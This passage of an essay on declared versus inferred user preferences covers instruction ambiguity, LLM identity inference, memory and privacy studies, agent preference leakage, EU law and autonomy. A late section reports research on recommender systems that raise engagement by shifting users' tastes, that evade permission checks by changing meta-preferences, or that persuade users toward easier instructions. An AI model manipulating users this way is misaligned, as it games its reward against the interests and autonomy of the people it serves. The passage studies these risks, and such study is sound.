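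Some wishes didn't fit any of the controls. Six people wanted more variety or balance, and one wanted about a tenth of the feed chosen without regard to their preferences. They couldn't name the unfamiliar things they hoped to see, so the system would have had to choose for them.

### One instruction and the cases it leaves open

Ana's note included the instruction "Don't suggest any war films until my father leaves on Sunday." A film service would have to decide a lot before following it, even though the instruction is recent, concrete and grammatical, and Ana wrote it herself.

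*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 research papers about interactive AI systems, mostly for writing, coding and design. It distinguishes three situations in which an instruction leaves a detail open. The user may not mind how the system settles it. They may have an answer in mind but not have given it. Or they may have no answer yet, but would accept some possibilities and reject others on seeing them.

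| What Ana's instruction doesn't settle | Ana's likely state of mind | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| What to suggest instead | Many programmes would do | Choose one |
| Whether the ban covers Sunday evening | She knows when her father's train leaves | Ask her |
| Whether a comedy set in an army camp counts | She hasn't thought about it | Show her the title |
| Whether her father can still find a war film by searching | She may not have thought about it | Leave the search alone, or ask |
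| What happens if he stays until Tuesday | She would probably extend the ban | Check on Sunday |

The middle column is the difficult one because the sentence doesn't specify which details Ana cares about. The service has to infer that before it can choose between acting, asking and showing her something. If it wrongly infers that she doesn't mind, it will act when it should have asked.

The right answer also depends on why she gave the instruction. If war films upset her father, a documentary about wounded veterans would be a poor suggestion, but the army comedy might be fine. If she is tired of battle scenes, the documentary might be fine too. The only reason she has given is that her father chose the last one.

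Adding a definition helps only up to a point. "A war film is any film in which soldiers fight" would block a fantasy with one large battle and allow a drama set entirely in a prisoner-of-war camp. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised this problem in 1958 with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but somebody still has to decide whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Ana could avoid interpretation by listing forty titles. The service could follow that list exactly, but the list wouldn't cover any other film.

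Not every gap is worth a question. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, argued in 1999 that software should compare the expected costs of acting and asking. In a simple version, $p$ is the chance that the system's guess is wrong, $L$ is the cost of a mistake and $c$ is the cost of interrupting. The system should ask when

$$p \times L > c$$

Suppose Ana would pay 20 cents to avoid being interrupted by a question and 10 cents to avoid an unwelcome suggestion. If the service has a 30% chance of being wrong about the army comedy, the expected loss from guessing is 3 cents, so it should guess. An assistant booking a non-refundable $400 hotel room might have only a 5% chance of being wrong, but the expected loss is $20, so it should ask. The calculation is sensible, but the chance of being wrong is itself based on an estimate of what Ana wants. The calculation also assumes that she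 has an answer to give. If she has never thought about army comedies, she may make one up when asked.

A service could try to avoid judging doubtful cases by excluding all of them. Ana would lose little, only a few films out of 17,000. Goyal and colleagues chose the opposite policy for Pilot and made exclusions match more narrowly than other rules, because users can see an unwanted post but not one that a filter has wrongly removed. Both policies are defensible, and the choice depends on which mistake the user would mind more.

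Almost none of the systems that Ram and colleagues reviewed separated a tentative wish from a firm commitment, so most would treat "I might eat less meat" the same as "I don't eat meat". Few recorded which parts of an instruction came from the user and which the software had suggested. The review left out systems that mainly make recommendations, so film services and feeds may handle these distinctions differently.

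### When a stated identity doesn't hold

A statement of identity such as "I'm a man" should be easier to apply than a preference such as "no war films", because it leaves far fewer unclear cases. A chatbot that has read it would seem to have no reason to guess. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested whether language models stop guessing once users state their identity.

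They wrote simulated conversations in which a user gave their age, gender, race or social class, or none of these, and then asked for six pieces of advice. Some conversations were about neutral subjects such as bread or watching films. In others, the user mentioned things people stereotypically associate with a different group. For example, a user might say he was a man and then ask about clothing design.

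To find out what the models inferred about users, the researchers inserted the words "I think the gender of this user is" and measured the probability each model gave to each possible ending. They also used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the user's group from the numbers inside the model. Finally, they asked the models questions a user might ask, such as "What is my race?"

When the conversation topics were neutral, the three models mostly kept the information they had been given. All three still rated the user's stated social class as the most likely at the end of at least 99% of conversations. They were less reliable on gender, and Google's Gemma still rated the stated gender as the most likely in only 69% of conversations. When the topics fitted a stereotype of another group, the models' assumptions shifted away from the stated identity for several groups, and for gender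 this happened in all three models.

Wrong assumptions can affect the help people receive. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier research in which chatbots gave longer and more detailed answers to users they inferred were men. Users would also struggle to discover the mistake, because some models avoided naming the user's group when asked directly.

The models were small and open, with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and larger assistants may retain a stated identity better. The users also stated their identity only once, at the start, and an assistant that reread a profile before each reply might do better. The researchers counteracted the stereotypes by using what the probes had learned to shift the model's internal numbers towards the stated identity. A developer can therefore make the stated identity override the stereotypes, but users can't do this just by stating it.

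### Letting the software write the first draft

People who struggle to describe themselves from scratch could instead correct a description written by software. Shang, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, tried this with 20 employees of one organisation, to help AI agents write messages in each person's style. A language model read 90 days of their meeting transcripts and chats, scored each person from 1 to 5 on 92 statements, such as "I always have a lot to say", and quoted examples to support its scores. Participants scored themselves on the same statements before they saw the model's scores. The two scores were identical for 24% of the statements and differed by 1.4 points on average.

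The statements covered 23 traits, and participants went through the draft trait by trait.

| Participant's verdict on the draft | Number of reviews |
|---|---|
| Agreed with it | 141 |
| Rejected it and kept their own rating | 142 |
| Settled on something in between | 42 |
| Changed their own rating to match it | 31 |
| Gave no clear verdict | 55 |

(The paper elsewhere gives 99 reviews as ending in a compromise, but only 42 makes the total come to 411.)

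People didn't accept the software's conclusions uncritically. They caught sarcasm that it had taken literally and other people's remarks that it had attributed to the host of a meeting. One pointed out that directing conversations was part of their job, not a personal style. But they had good conditions for catching errors. They had already committed to a rating, the screen marked large disagreements in red, and they were in a two-hour paid study. An assistant that shows a busy user a finished profile with an "Approve" button provides none of these conditions.

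The 31 changes of mind are hard to interpret. Some participants remembered things they had forgotten, such as making colleagues laugh. But the software rated practically everyone as more precise and orderly than they rated themselves, by 1.69 points on average. After reading its examples, two participants decided that they had underrated how structured they were. They may have been right, or they may have accepted a flattering rating that nearly everyone received.

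People easily accept flattering descriptions of themselves. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch, telling them each sketch was individual, and they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Quoted evidence like ASPECT's should make errors easier to spot, but it can also make a selective account more persuasive. Researchers could measure the risk by planting a few false entries in each draft and counting how many people remove them.

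Shang and colleagues also compared the draft profiles with participants' own ratings as a basis for writing workplace messages. For each of ten situations, participants ranked three unlabelled replies. They ranked the reply based on the draft first 42.5% of the time, a generic reply 32.5%, and the reply based on their own ratings 25.0%. This is a poor result for self-description, although questionnaire scores are an odd way to tell an agent how to write, and participants couldn't give direct instructions such as "keep it short and don't sound excited". The replies based on the draft also drew on examples from the person's messages. The software used the uncorrected draft, so the comparison doesn't test whether people's corrections improved anything.

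Some participants disagreed with the draft profile for reasons other than accuracy. One accepted that the software had correctly found signs of worry in their messages, but wanted to appear less worried at work. Lowering the worry score would make the description false, but an agent that followed the accurate score would keep sounding worried. The profile therefore needs a separate instruction about how the participant wants to sound. The participant has to supply it, because nothing in the 90 days of messages shows that they would rather have sounded calm.

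## Does declaring protect privacy better than being observed?

The basic privacy argument for declaration is that people can describe what a task requires and leave out the rest, while observation also records whatever else happens. An employee who asked ASPECT for calm-sounding messages would have disclosed one wish instead of 90 days of conversations, including what colleagues had said. Ana's viewing log shows when she is at home, how late she stays up, and that her habits change when her father visits. Her note reveals only one of these details, the visit.

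A declaration also gives the user a record she can read, and a service can follow it without inferring her health, religion or sexuality. But this protects her privacy only if the service stops tracking her behaviour. If the service adds the declaration to the behavioural data it already collects, as Threads and Instagram do with their controls, it has more information about her than before.

### What likes and sentences give away

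In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed how much a company could learn from trivial behaviour. They reduced the Facebook likes of each of about 58,000 American volunteers to 100 numbers, then used these to predict facts the volunteers had given in profiles or questionnaires. Given one gay man and one straight man at random, the model scored the gay man as more likely to be gay 88% of the time. Given a Democrat and a Republican, it ranked them correctly 85% of the time. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay, so hiding the obvious likes would have protected very few of them.

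The 88% doesn't mean the model could correctly label 88% of men. Suppose that 50 men in 1,000 are gay, and that gay and straight men's scores follow bell curves of the same width. A cut-off low enough to flag 40 of the 50 gay men would also flag nearly 200 straight men, so about five in six of the men flagged would be straight. A wrong guess can still harm a man if an employer or a hostile government acts on it, and he may never learn about the guess.

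Language models can infer personal attributes from ordinary writing. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as age, income and place of birth. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. One user had complained about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and the model inferred that the user lived in Melbourne, a city known for that manoeuvre. Human annotators supplied the correct answers, so the test covered only attributes that people could also work out. But the model cost about a hundredth as much as the annotators, which makes it practical to profile people on a large scale.

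A declaration is text, so a model can draw inferences from it too. If Ana asks never to see adverts for alcohol, a model may guess that she is recovering from an addiction. Choosing what to write doesn't let her control what others conclude from it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna et al., 2026) cites research in which people struggled to anticipate what a language model could infer from their text, and to reword it to prevent those inferences.

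### What ChatGPT kept about its users

Text can also end up in a profile without the writer intending it. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, recruited through the website Prolific. The users had requested their data from OpenAI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and donated it to the researchers. The researchers searched it for every use of ChatGPT's memory tool and found 2,050 entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

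| Finding | How the researchers obtained it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 96% of entries had no detected request to remember | They searched the user's message for terms such as "remember", "store" and "forget" | The search could miss other wording, such as "keep this in mind" |
| 28% contained personal data | GPT-4o applied the GDPR's definitions to each entry | GPT-4o agreed with human checkers only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 |
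| 52% contained psychological content | GPT-4o looked for seven kinds of mental state, such as beliefs and emotions | The categories include ordinary wishes and preferences |

The paper's listed search terms are all in English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the 96% may be too high. Only a very large error would change the conclusion, however. The search found 84 requests, and if the true number were ten times higher, ChatGPT would still have saved 59% of the entries without being asked.

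The 28% figure is probably far too low under the GDPR, which counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data. Even "User likes Nirvana" qualifies if it belongs to a named account. The figure is more useful as a count of entries with conspicuous details, such as a name or a person's economic circumstances.

About 7% of the entries, roughly 140, contained data that the GDPR treats as especially sensitive, most often about health. OpenAI says it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks, but the 84 detected requests would not account for all of these entries even if every request had concerned sensitive matters.

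Most of the "psychological content" was less intimate than the term suggests. Desires, a category that covers any preference or goal, appeared in 73% of the entries with such content. Emotions appeared in 14% of them, or about 7% of all entries. Some entries were clearly private, such as one that recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions.

Most entries were faithful to what people had written. GPT-4o classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing the user's words, 14% as following logically from them, and 9% as having weak or no support. The entry about Nirvana had weak support, because the user had only asked for similar bands. But an entry can be faithful without the user having consented to it. Someone who mentions being lonely while asking for weekend plans does so to get a better answer, and may not expect it to be stored months later. Saved entries are also only part of what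 ChatGPT now remembers.

Dash and colleagues tried to limit the problem by having software reword questions before ChatGPT received them. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test with 36 questions, human checkers judged that nearly all the reworded questions revealed less and that about nine in ten still got an equally useful answer. The reworded question no longer says that the user smokes, but it still comes from the user's account, so a system that looked for patterns could still guess that they do.

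### Which guesses people mind

Many inferences don't bother people. Monteiro and colleagues had 18 American ChatGPT users upload their conversation histories to a tool that drew inferences from them. Each person rated about 12 inferences. Participants chose half, and the tool added others that it classified as sensitive. Average comfort across the 215 ratings was 4.0 out of 5, and people reported more interest than distress. Still, 14 of the 18 gave at least one inference a comfort rating of 1 or 2.

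People were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. These 23 inferences had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for 12 that were intrusive but expected. One woman found an inference that she might be socially isolated. She didn't say it was wrong, but she hadn't realised her conversations could reveal it. Declaring has a clear advantage here because people already know what they have written about themselves.

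Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences that they considered inaccurate, but also with 15 that they considered accurate. One inaccurate inference arose because a participant pasted a job advertisement into a conversation and the tool treated it as a description of them. The accurate ones included inferences about gender identity and unpublished research. Participants wanted to correct the inaccurate inferences and restrict who could use the accurate ones.

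The largest differences in comfort depended on who would use the inference and for what:

| Use of the inference | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company improves later conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers choose which adverts to show | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Other companies' software acts for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

These answers fit the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting where people shared it. By that standard, ChatGPT can infer that someone is a beginner at chess and simplify its explanations without violating their privacy. But passing what they wrote about their back pain to an insurer would violate it, even though they declared the information themselves.

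The eighteen participants knew AI well and were willing to upload their chats to a research tool, so they may be more relaxed about privacy than most people. They also rated the tool's inferences, which may differ from ChatGPT's. Each question paired a different company with a different use, so the ratings can't show whether people would object less to an advertiser that used the inference for something else.

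### What an agent reveals while shopping

An agent that acts on a user's declaration can reveal private information about what the user values, even if the user never declared it. This is called preference leakage. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested whether a seller could learn the most a customer would pay by talking to the customer's agent.

In 720 simulated conversations, a buyer agent and a seller agent discussed wireless headphones for up to four turns. Half of the buyer agents had a written profile with no dollar amount. One profile described a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters", and another described an audiophile who had spent thousands on equipment. The researchers had assigned each of the six profiles a spending limit from $50 to $500. The other half had one of those amounts as a budget and strict orders to keep it confidential. Another model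 then read each conversation and estimated the buyer's spending limit.

Alavi and Nozari measured leakage by the slope, which is the average rise in the estimate for each extra dollar in the buyer's limit. The slope was 1.00 when the agent had a profile and 0.21 when it had a confidential budget. Individual estimates were still off by an average of $48 with the profiles and $92 with the budgets.

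The researchers then used software to remove personal details, including jobs, hobbies, possessions and remarks about money, from the conversations with profiled agents. The slope fell only to 0.93.

| Profile | Assigned limit | Average estimate | Average estimate without personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate student | $50 | $88 | $91 |
| New graduate in a first job | $100 | $104 | $112 |
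| Young marketing professional | $150 | $163 | $173 |
| Travelling consultant | $200 | $260 | $241 |
| Music enthusiast | $300 | $377 | $366 |
| Audiophile | $500 | $510 | $486 |

Removing the details barely improved privacy because the agents' behaviour also reflected the users they were shopping for. The student's agent questioned whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's agent asked about driver impedance and didn't object to a price of $399.99. An agent that behaved the same way for everyone would reveal less, but it would also be worse at choosing headphones for either of them. The seller can learn about a user without seeing the declaration, by observing the agent that follows it.

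The removal wasn't perfect, as one supposedly cleaned conversation still opened with a request for something "reasonably priced" and "nothing too fancy". In a separate test, Alavi and Nozari left all financial language out of the profiles before the agents began shopping, and the slope fell to 0.85. The estimate for the student rose to $142, so leaving out the words "tight budget" did hide some information.

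The larger doubt is whether the result applies to real people. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both buyer and seller and made the estimates, and no human bought anything. The researchers decided what each invented customer would pay, so the experiment shows that one copy of a model could recognise the kind of customer another copy was representing. A real graduate student might happily spend $300 on headphones, which would make the estimate badly wrong. Unlike the agents with budgets, the agents with profiles weren't told to hide anything, so comparing the two slopes can't show how much such an instruction would help.

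The simulated seller didn't use the estimates to raise its prices, but a real one could. Alavi and Nozari suggest changing how delegation works, for example by putting an anonymising intermediary between buyer and seller, though this would reduce personalisation. Shopping without an agent doesn't avoid the problem either. Alavi and Nozari cite earlier research in which browsing histories alone gave good estimates of what people would pay.

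### A market for plans

Sellers would have good reason to pay for information like this. In 2024 Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge warned of an "intention economy", in which companies use language models to draw out, predict and influence people's plans, and sell access to those plans. Advertisers, who already pay for people's attention, could bid to influence a decision while someone was still discussing it with an assistant.

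A declared intent could be worth more than an inferred one because it is more certain and more detailed. A browsing history may suggest that someone is thinking about Lisbon. The request "I need a quiet hotel in Lisbon by Thursday, and I can't change the dates" also reveals that the traveller has little time to look for a better price. The limits and exceptions that help an assistant meet a request can be just as useful to a seller.

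In a 2012 book, the writer Doc Searls had already used the phrase "intention economy" for a market he wanted, in which customers announce what they need and companies compete to supply it. Both kinds of market could use the same sentence about Lisbon. In Searls's version the traveller decides who receives it and on what terms, while Chaudhary and Penn fear that the assistant's owner will decide.

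Their warning was mostly a forecast, based on companies' announcements and research rather than evidence of an existing trade. Part of it is now closer to happening. Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced adverts personalised to the context of a conversation. These adverts make users' intentions a source of revenue, but that doesn't show that OpenAI sells what users write, because a company can charge a hotel for an advert without telling the hotel what the traveller wrote.

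### Everything in one place

A portable profile creates another risk, because a thief who breaks into it may get everything. Suppose ten services each hold a different tenth of what Ana has disclosed, with a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one tenth leaks, but almost no chance that all of it does. If one store with the same 2% risk holds everything, a leak is less likely, but a full breach exposes everything she has disclosed.

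The expected amount of leaked data is the same in both cases. The single store is more dangerous if the pieces reveal more together than apart, as a home address and holiday dates would. It could still be safer if its operator protects it much better than ten ordinary companies would. Ana is worst off if each of the ten services keeps a copy of her whole profile, because a breach of any one of them would then expose all of it. Limiting each service to the entries it needs would reduce that risk, but not the damage from a breach of the store itself.

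Being able to inspect the record is one of the main benefits of declaration, but a readable profile is also easier for other people to misuse. A jealous partner or a border officer who insisted on seeing Ana's profile could read about her health, family and plans in a minute, whereas they could learn little from her factor of 0.98. An employer might pressure applicants to share their profiles while calling it voluntary.

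### How European law treats a guess

The GDPR covers inferences as well as declarations. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that personal data can include opinions and assessments about a person, so a company can't escape the law by saying it inferred the information itself. But people have weaker rights over what a company infers than over what they tell it.

| Right under the GDPR | Declared: Ana's note | Observed: her viewing log | Inferred: "prefers short episodes" |
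|---|---|---|---|
| Get a copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct mistakes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a prediction is hard to prove wrong |
| Have it in a form that another service can use | Yes | Yes | No |

The last right covers data that a person has "provided" and that the company processes on the basis of their consent or a contract. European regulators interpret "provided" to include records of how someone used a service, but not the conclusions a company draws from those records. Ana could still ask to see the inference about short episodes and copy it into her own profile by hand.

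Inferences are hard to correct because many are probabilities. If a shop calculates a 60% chance that a customer is pregnant and she isn't, the estimate may still be sound. She can instead object to the profiling, and the shop must then stop using her data for direct marketing.

The GDPR has stricter rules for data that reveals sensitive facts such as a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Companies generally need explicit consent or another specific exception to use it. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that these rules also cover data that reveals such facts indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation. A declaration such as "no pork" could therefore count as sensitive if a service used it to infer religion.

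Declaring something doesn't give a company permission to collect more data on the same subject. Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this didn't entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation, such as data from outside websites, to personalise adverts. A separate law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), forbids online platforms to show any adverts targeted by profiling people with sensitive data.

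The GDPR may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that under one amendment, data that someone could use to identify an individual would not always have counted as personal. A company that held a viewing log under a code number might then have argued that the GDPR didn't cover the log.

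The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. It kept the existing definition but accepted changes that would let companies use some sensitive data to train AI, with safeguards. The campaign group noyb objected in *AI* (2026) that the changes create "massive loopholes for AI". The European Parliament must agree its own position before the final negotiations can start. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, a report by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, said that disagreements within the Parliament's largest group had paused its talks. The existing rules remain in force for now.

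### The right to a feed without a profile

The DSA also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Facebook and Instagram had this option, but the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025, complaining that the option was hard to find and that the apps kept switching back to the profiled feed.

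The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October. Fabbri (2026) explains in *Ineffective by design* that the judges did not consider moving to another part of the app a deliberate choice to return to profiling. Having to choose again each time caused "choice fatigue". The court ordered Meta to make the option without profiling easy to reach and to remember the user's choice after the app closes, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

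Meta made the changes for most Dutch users in January 2026. It also appealed, but before the hearing it dropped its objections to the finding that it had broken the law. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment* (2026) of 10 March upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. The court didn't decide whether Meta could remove other functions from the non-profiled feed, because Bits of Freedom had attached no claim to that complaint. A user who refuses profiling may therefore still get a less useful app.

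The result isn't final. Both rulings came from urgent proceedings, and Meta told the appeal court that it would contest the finding in a full case. Meta has also taken the urgent case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which, according to Fabbri, had still not ruled in July. The orders protect only Dutch users, and the European Commission hasn't said exactly how platforms elsewhere should design the option.

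Bits of Freedom (2026) says that most Dutch users can now choose a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they follow. The feed shows them what they asked for without using a profile of their interests. But the part of the DSA that covers this choice regulates how a platform recommends posts, not what it records. Meta can still log which posts users open in the chronological feed, and the GDPR determines whether it may use that log to choose their adverts.

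## Does declaration give people more say over their own lives?

Dutch Instagram users can now choose a feed that doesn't rely on a profile of them, and the app no longer undoes that choice. Philosophers, though, usually define autonomy as governing oneself, however many options a person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) sorts accounts of what self-government requires into four overlapping groups, and a declaration would help more on some accounts than on others.

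| Account | A person governs herself when | What declaring a preference could add |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Her motive fits her own higher-order desires, values or plans | A record of what she endorses |
| Responsiveness to reasons | She can recognise good reasons and act on them | Little, unless she was well informed when she wrote it |
| Responsiveness to reasoning | She can examine her motives and change them | An occasion to reflect, if she takes it |
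| Incompatibilism | Causes beyond her control don't determine her choice | Nothing, since such causes could lie behind a sentence as easily as a click |

### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt, whose work inspired many of the coherence accounts, argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in wanting to have some desires and not others. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. On Frankfurt's account, people have free will when they act on the desire they want to act on. An unwilling addict lacks this freedom because he takes the drug while wanting not to act on his craving. Another addict might be content with his habit and take the same drug at the same times.

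A platform faces the same difficulty with two people who watch videos until one in the morning. Their logs could match to the second, though one is happy with the habit and the other has what Ashton and Franklin call a guilty pleasure, something she likes but wishes she didn't. The log contains only the desire that won. To learn whether she endorses it, the platform would have to ask, and this is the best argument that Frankfurt's account offers for declaration. (Frankfurt also described the "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires wins. A settings page would probably get an answer out of him anyway.)

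But people can endorse a desire without much thought, or because others do. A trainee lawyer might write "I want to be someone who answers email at midnight" because everyone in her office talks that way. One could ask whether she endorses this ambition, then whether she endorses that endorsement, and so on without an obvious end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first tried to end this regress with "decisive commitments", and later with satisfaction, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance. Brainwashing could also leave someone satisfied, so some philosophers add conditions about how the person came to hold the attitude, a history that profile entries rarely include.

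Behaviour can supply some of the missing evidence. If the lawyer keeps turning her midnight notifications off and on again, she shows the restlessness Frankfurt had in mind, and her assistant should ask her about the entry before enforcing it.

A person's considered judgment doesn't always reflect who she is either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who concludes that she has an overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, but can't recognise herself in doing so. Franklin and colleagues add that some people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. They don't think a weak wish about what to desire should automatically take priority over a strong desire.

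### Wants that fit the options

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in a 1983 book to explain adaptive preferences, which shift to fit what is available without the person intending it. He contrasted these with deliberately training yourself to like something, as Ashton and Franklin's mushroom-hater might.

Martha Nussbaum argued in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some existing preferences are a poor basis for social policy. One of the Indian women she wrote about, Jayamma, carried bricks for less than men earned and accepted this as the way things were. Another, Vasanti, stayed in an abusive marriage for years before she left. Either woman could have sincerely told an interviewer that she had no complaints.

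A declared profile could preserve a person's acceptance of limited options. For example, a woman whose firm has never promoted anyone part-time might tell a job-search assistant, "I'm not interested in management." The assistant would then leave out every management job, including those at firms where part-timers run departments. She would never learn that such firms exist, so nothing would prompt her to reconsider. Inferring her preferences from her behaviour would lead to the same result, because she has never applied for a management job. The assistant could at least ask whether her answer would change if the job were part-time.

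Philosophers disagree about whether Jayamma's original statement was autonomous. In *Autonomy, ethical*, Reath (1998) describes two kinds of account. One allows any values that a person accepts on her own. The other requires her to be able to revise her values in light of objective or fully reasonable ones. The second kind explains what seems wrong in Jayamma's case, but it also lets outsiders dismiss what a woman says about her own life. But *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that ordinary people tended to see such attitudes as rational, free and reflective of her identity. Staying can be sensible when the alternatives are bad, and it doesn't mean that she would refuse a better one.

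Nussbaum answered the charge of paternalism by arguing that governments should make sure people have certain options but not require anyone to use them. By analogy, the assistant could mention the part-time management jobs and then respect the woman's answer.

### One more episode

People can also use a declaration to limit their later choices. Suppose the viewer who wants one episode before bed adds "even if I ask for more" to her declaration on Sunday, then asks for another episode at eleven on Wednesday night.

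The service has good reasons to refuse. She made her rule in anticipation of this exact request, so the request alone doesn't show that she has changed her mind. If the service always gave in, the rule would be useless. Some coherence accounts also give weight to long-term plans because they help make a person more than a series of separate moments. Anderson (2003), in *Autonomy and the Authority of Personal Commitments*, doubts that anything inside one person's mind can explain why breaking such a commitment seems like self-betrayal, and looks to constraints between people instead. On a view like that, it could matter that she made the commitment to someone who can hold her to it, though a film service is an unusual choice for that role.

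She may also have a good reason to change her mind on Wednesday, such as learning that Thursday's early meeting is off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can govern themselves even when they defy limits they earlier tried to set for themselves. The earlier choice isn't always the wiser one, either. A person with an eating disorder might tell a shopping assistant never to order bread, even if they ask for it later, and the later request would be the healthier one.

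A third possibility is a procedure she agrees to in advance. She might decide on Sunday that the service should make her wait 20 minutes, then play another episode if she still wants it.

| Why she asks on Wednesday | If Sunday's rule always wins | If the latest request always wins | If she has to wait 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The episode ended on a cliffhanger | She goes to bed, as planned | She watches and may regret it | The urge may pass |
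| Tomorrow's meeting is off | She stops for no good reason | She watches | She watches, a little late |
| She now thinks the rule was too harsh | She is stuck with it | She is free of it | She is free of it after a short delay |

The wait works best overall because it separates a passing urge from a change of mind without the service having to guess. British gambling sites must use a similar procedure, letting customers lower a spending limit quickly but making them wait at least 24 hours to raise it. The length of the delay should depend on the harm waiting could cause. Someone who has capped her taxi spending shouldn't have to wait 20 minutes on a dark street to raise the cap.

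The procedure still favours the earlier self somewhat, because she chose the delay. It also needs someone trustworthy to run it, since a service that earns more when people watch more has a reason to make exceptions easy.

### When a system gains by changing people

A system rewarded for engagement can also gain by changing what people want. Suppose a news app has five good gardening articles a day and hundreds about political rows. A reader who loves gardening opens all five, or 1,825 a year. If the app shows her the political articles instead, she might open only two a day for the first month, acquire a taste for them, and open 20 a day for the rest of the year, making 6,760. A system that maximises clicks over a single day will show her gardening, because five is more than two, but one that maximises them over a year will show her politics. This can happen without anyone intending it,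 if the system is good at finding whatever produces the most clicks.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated such a system. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, and users got more out of items that pointed roughly the same way. All the users started with similar tastes, which could drift towards whatever they expected the feed to serve well. The researchers made users' choices more predictable in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement there.

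They compared a short-sighted recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole sequence. Then they trained a third, which was also rewarded for showing items that users would have valued with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations.

| Recommender | Value by users' tastes at the time | Value by their original tastes | Value by tastes formed under random recommendations |
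|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with credit for the other two measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but what it showed users had almost no value when judged by their original tastes. A company that looked only at engagement would have called the long-term recommender a success. The third recommender avoided most of this problem, as the researchers trained it to do. They describe its loss of engagement as slight, but it produced 30% less engagement than the ordinary long-term recommender, and few companies would willingly accept that.

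Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, so their simulation shows that the incentive can lead to manipulation, but not how often it does so in real feeds. They note that nobody has measured this in practice.

A dated declaration would give a real service a similar baseline. If the reader wrote "mostly gardening, please" in January and her feed was full of political rows in June, somebody could ask her whether she had meant to change. The service shouldn't simply enforce January's entry, though, because people welcome some changes, as when someone uses a music service to learn to love opera. Ashton and Franklin make this objection to Carroll and colleagues' method, which treats the way preferences drift under random recommendations as natural and penalises departures from it.

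Ashton and Franklin argue that a system has to know people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences, to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Franklin and colleagues add preferences about how the change happens. The opera learner may be glad to acquire the taste by hearing a little more each week, but not through a technique she can't detect. A system couldn't tell whether she had wanted to be led to opera from a log that might show she now plays it.

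Ashton and Franklin suggest that recommenders could ask permission before showing something likely to change a person's tastes, much as film classifications warn of violence. The recommender would have to predict the effect well. They also concede that it might get round the safeguard by changing the person's meta-preferences first, which leads back to the regress in Frankfurt's account.

Rewarding a system for fulfilling declarations wouldn't remove the incentive either. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a system rewarded for following users' instructions could do better by persuading them to give easier ones. A film service judged this way would benefit if users asked for "popular comedies" instead of "something that will surprise me".

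### Can an interviewer steer the answer?

The steering could begin while the user is still writing the declaration, especially if an AI system conducts the interview. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a conversation can shift people's values even when the model is told not to recommend anything. In three rounds, 200 American adults read a real request for advice, wrote a reply and completed a questionnaire about their own values. In one dilemma, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy.

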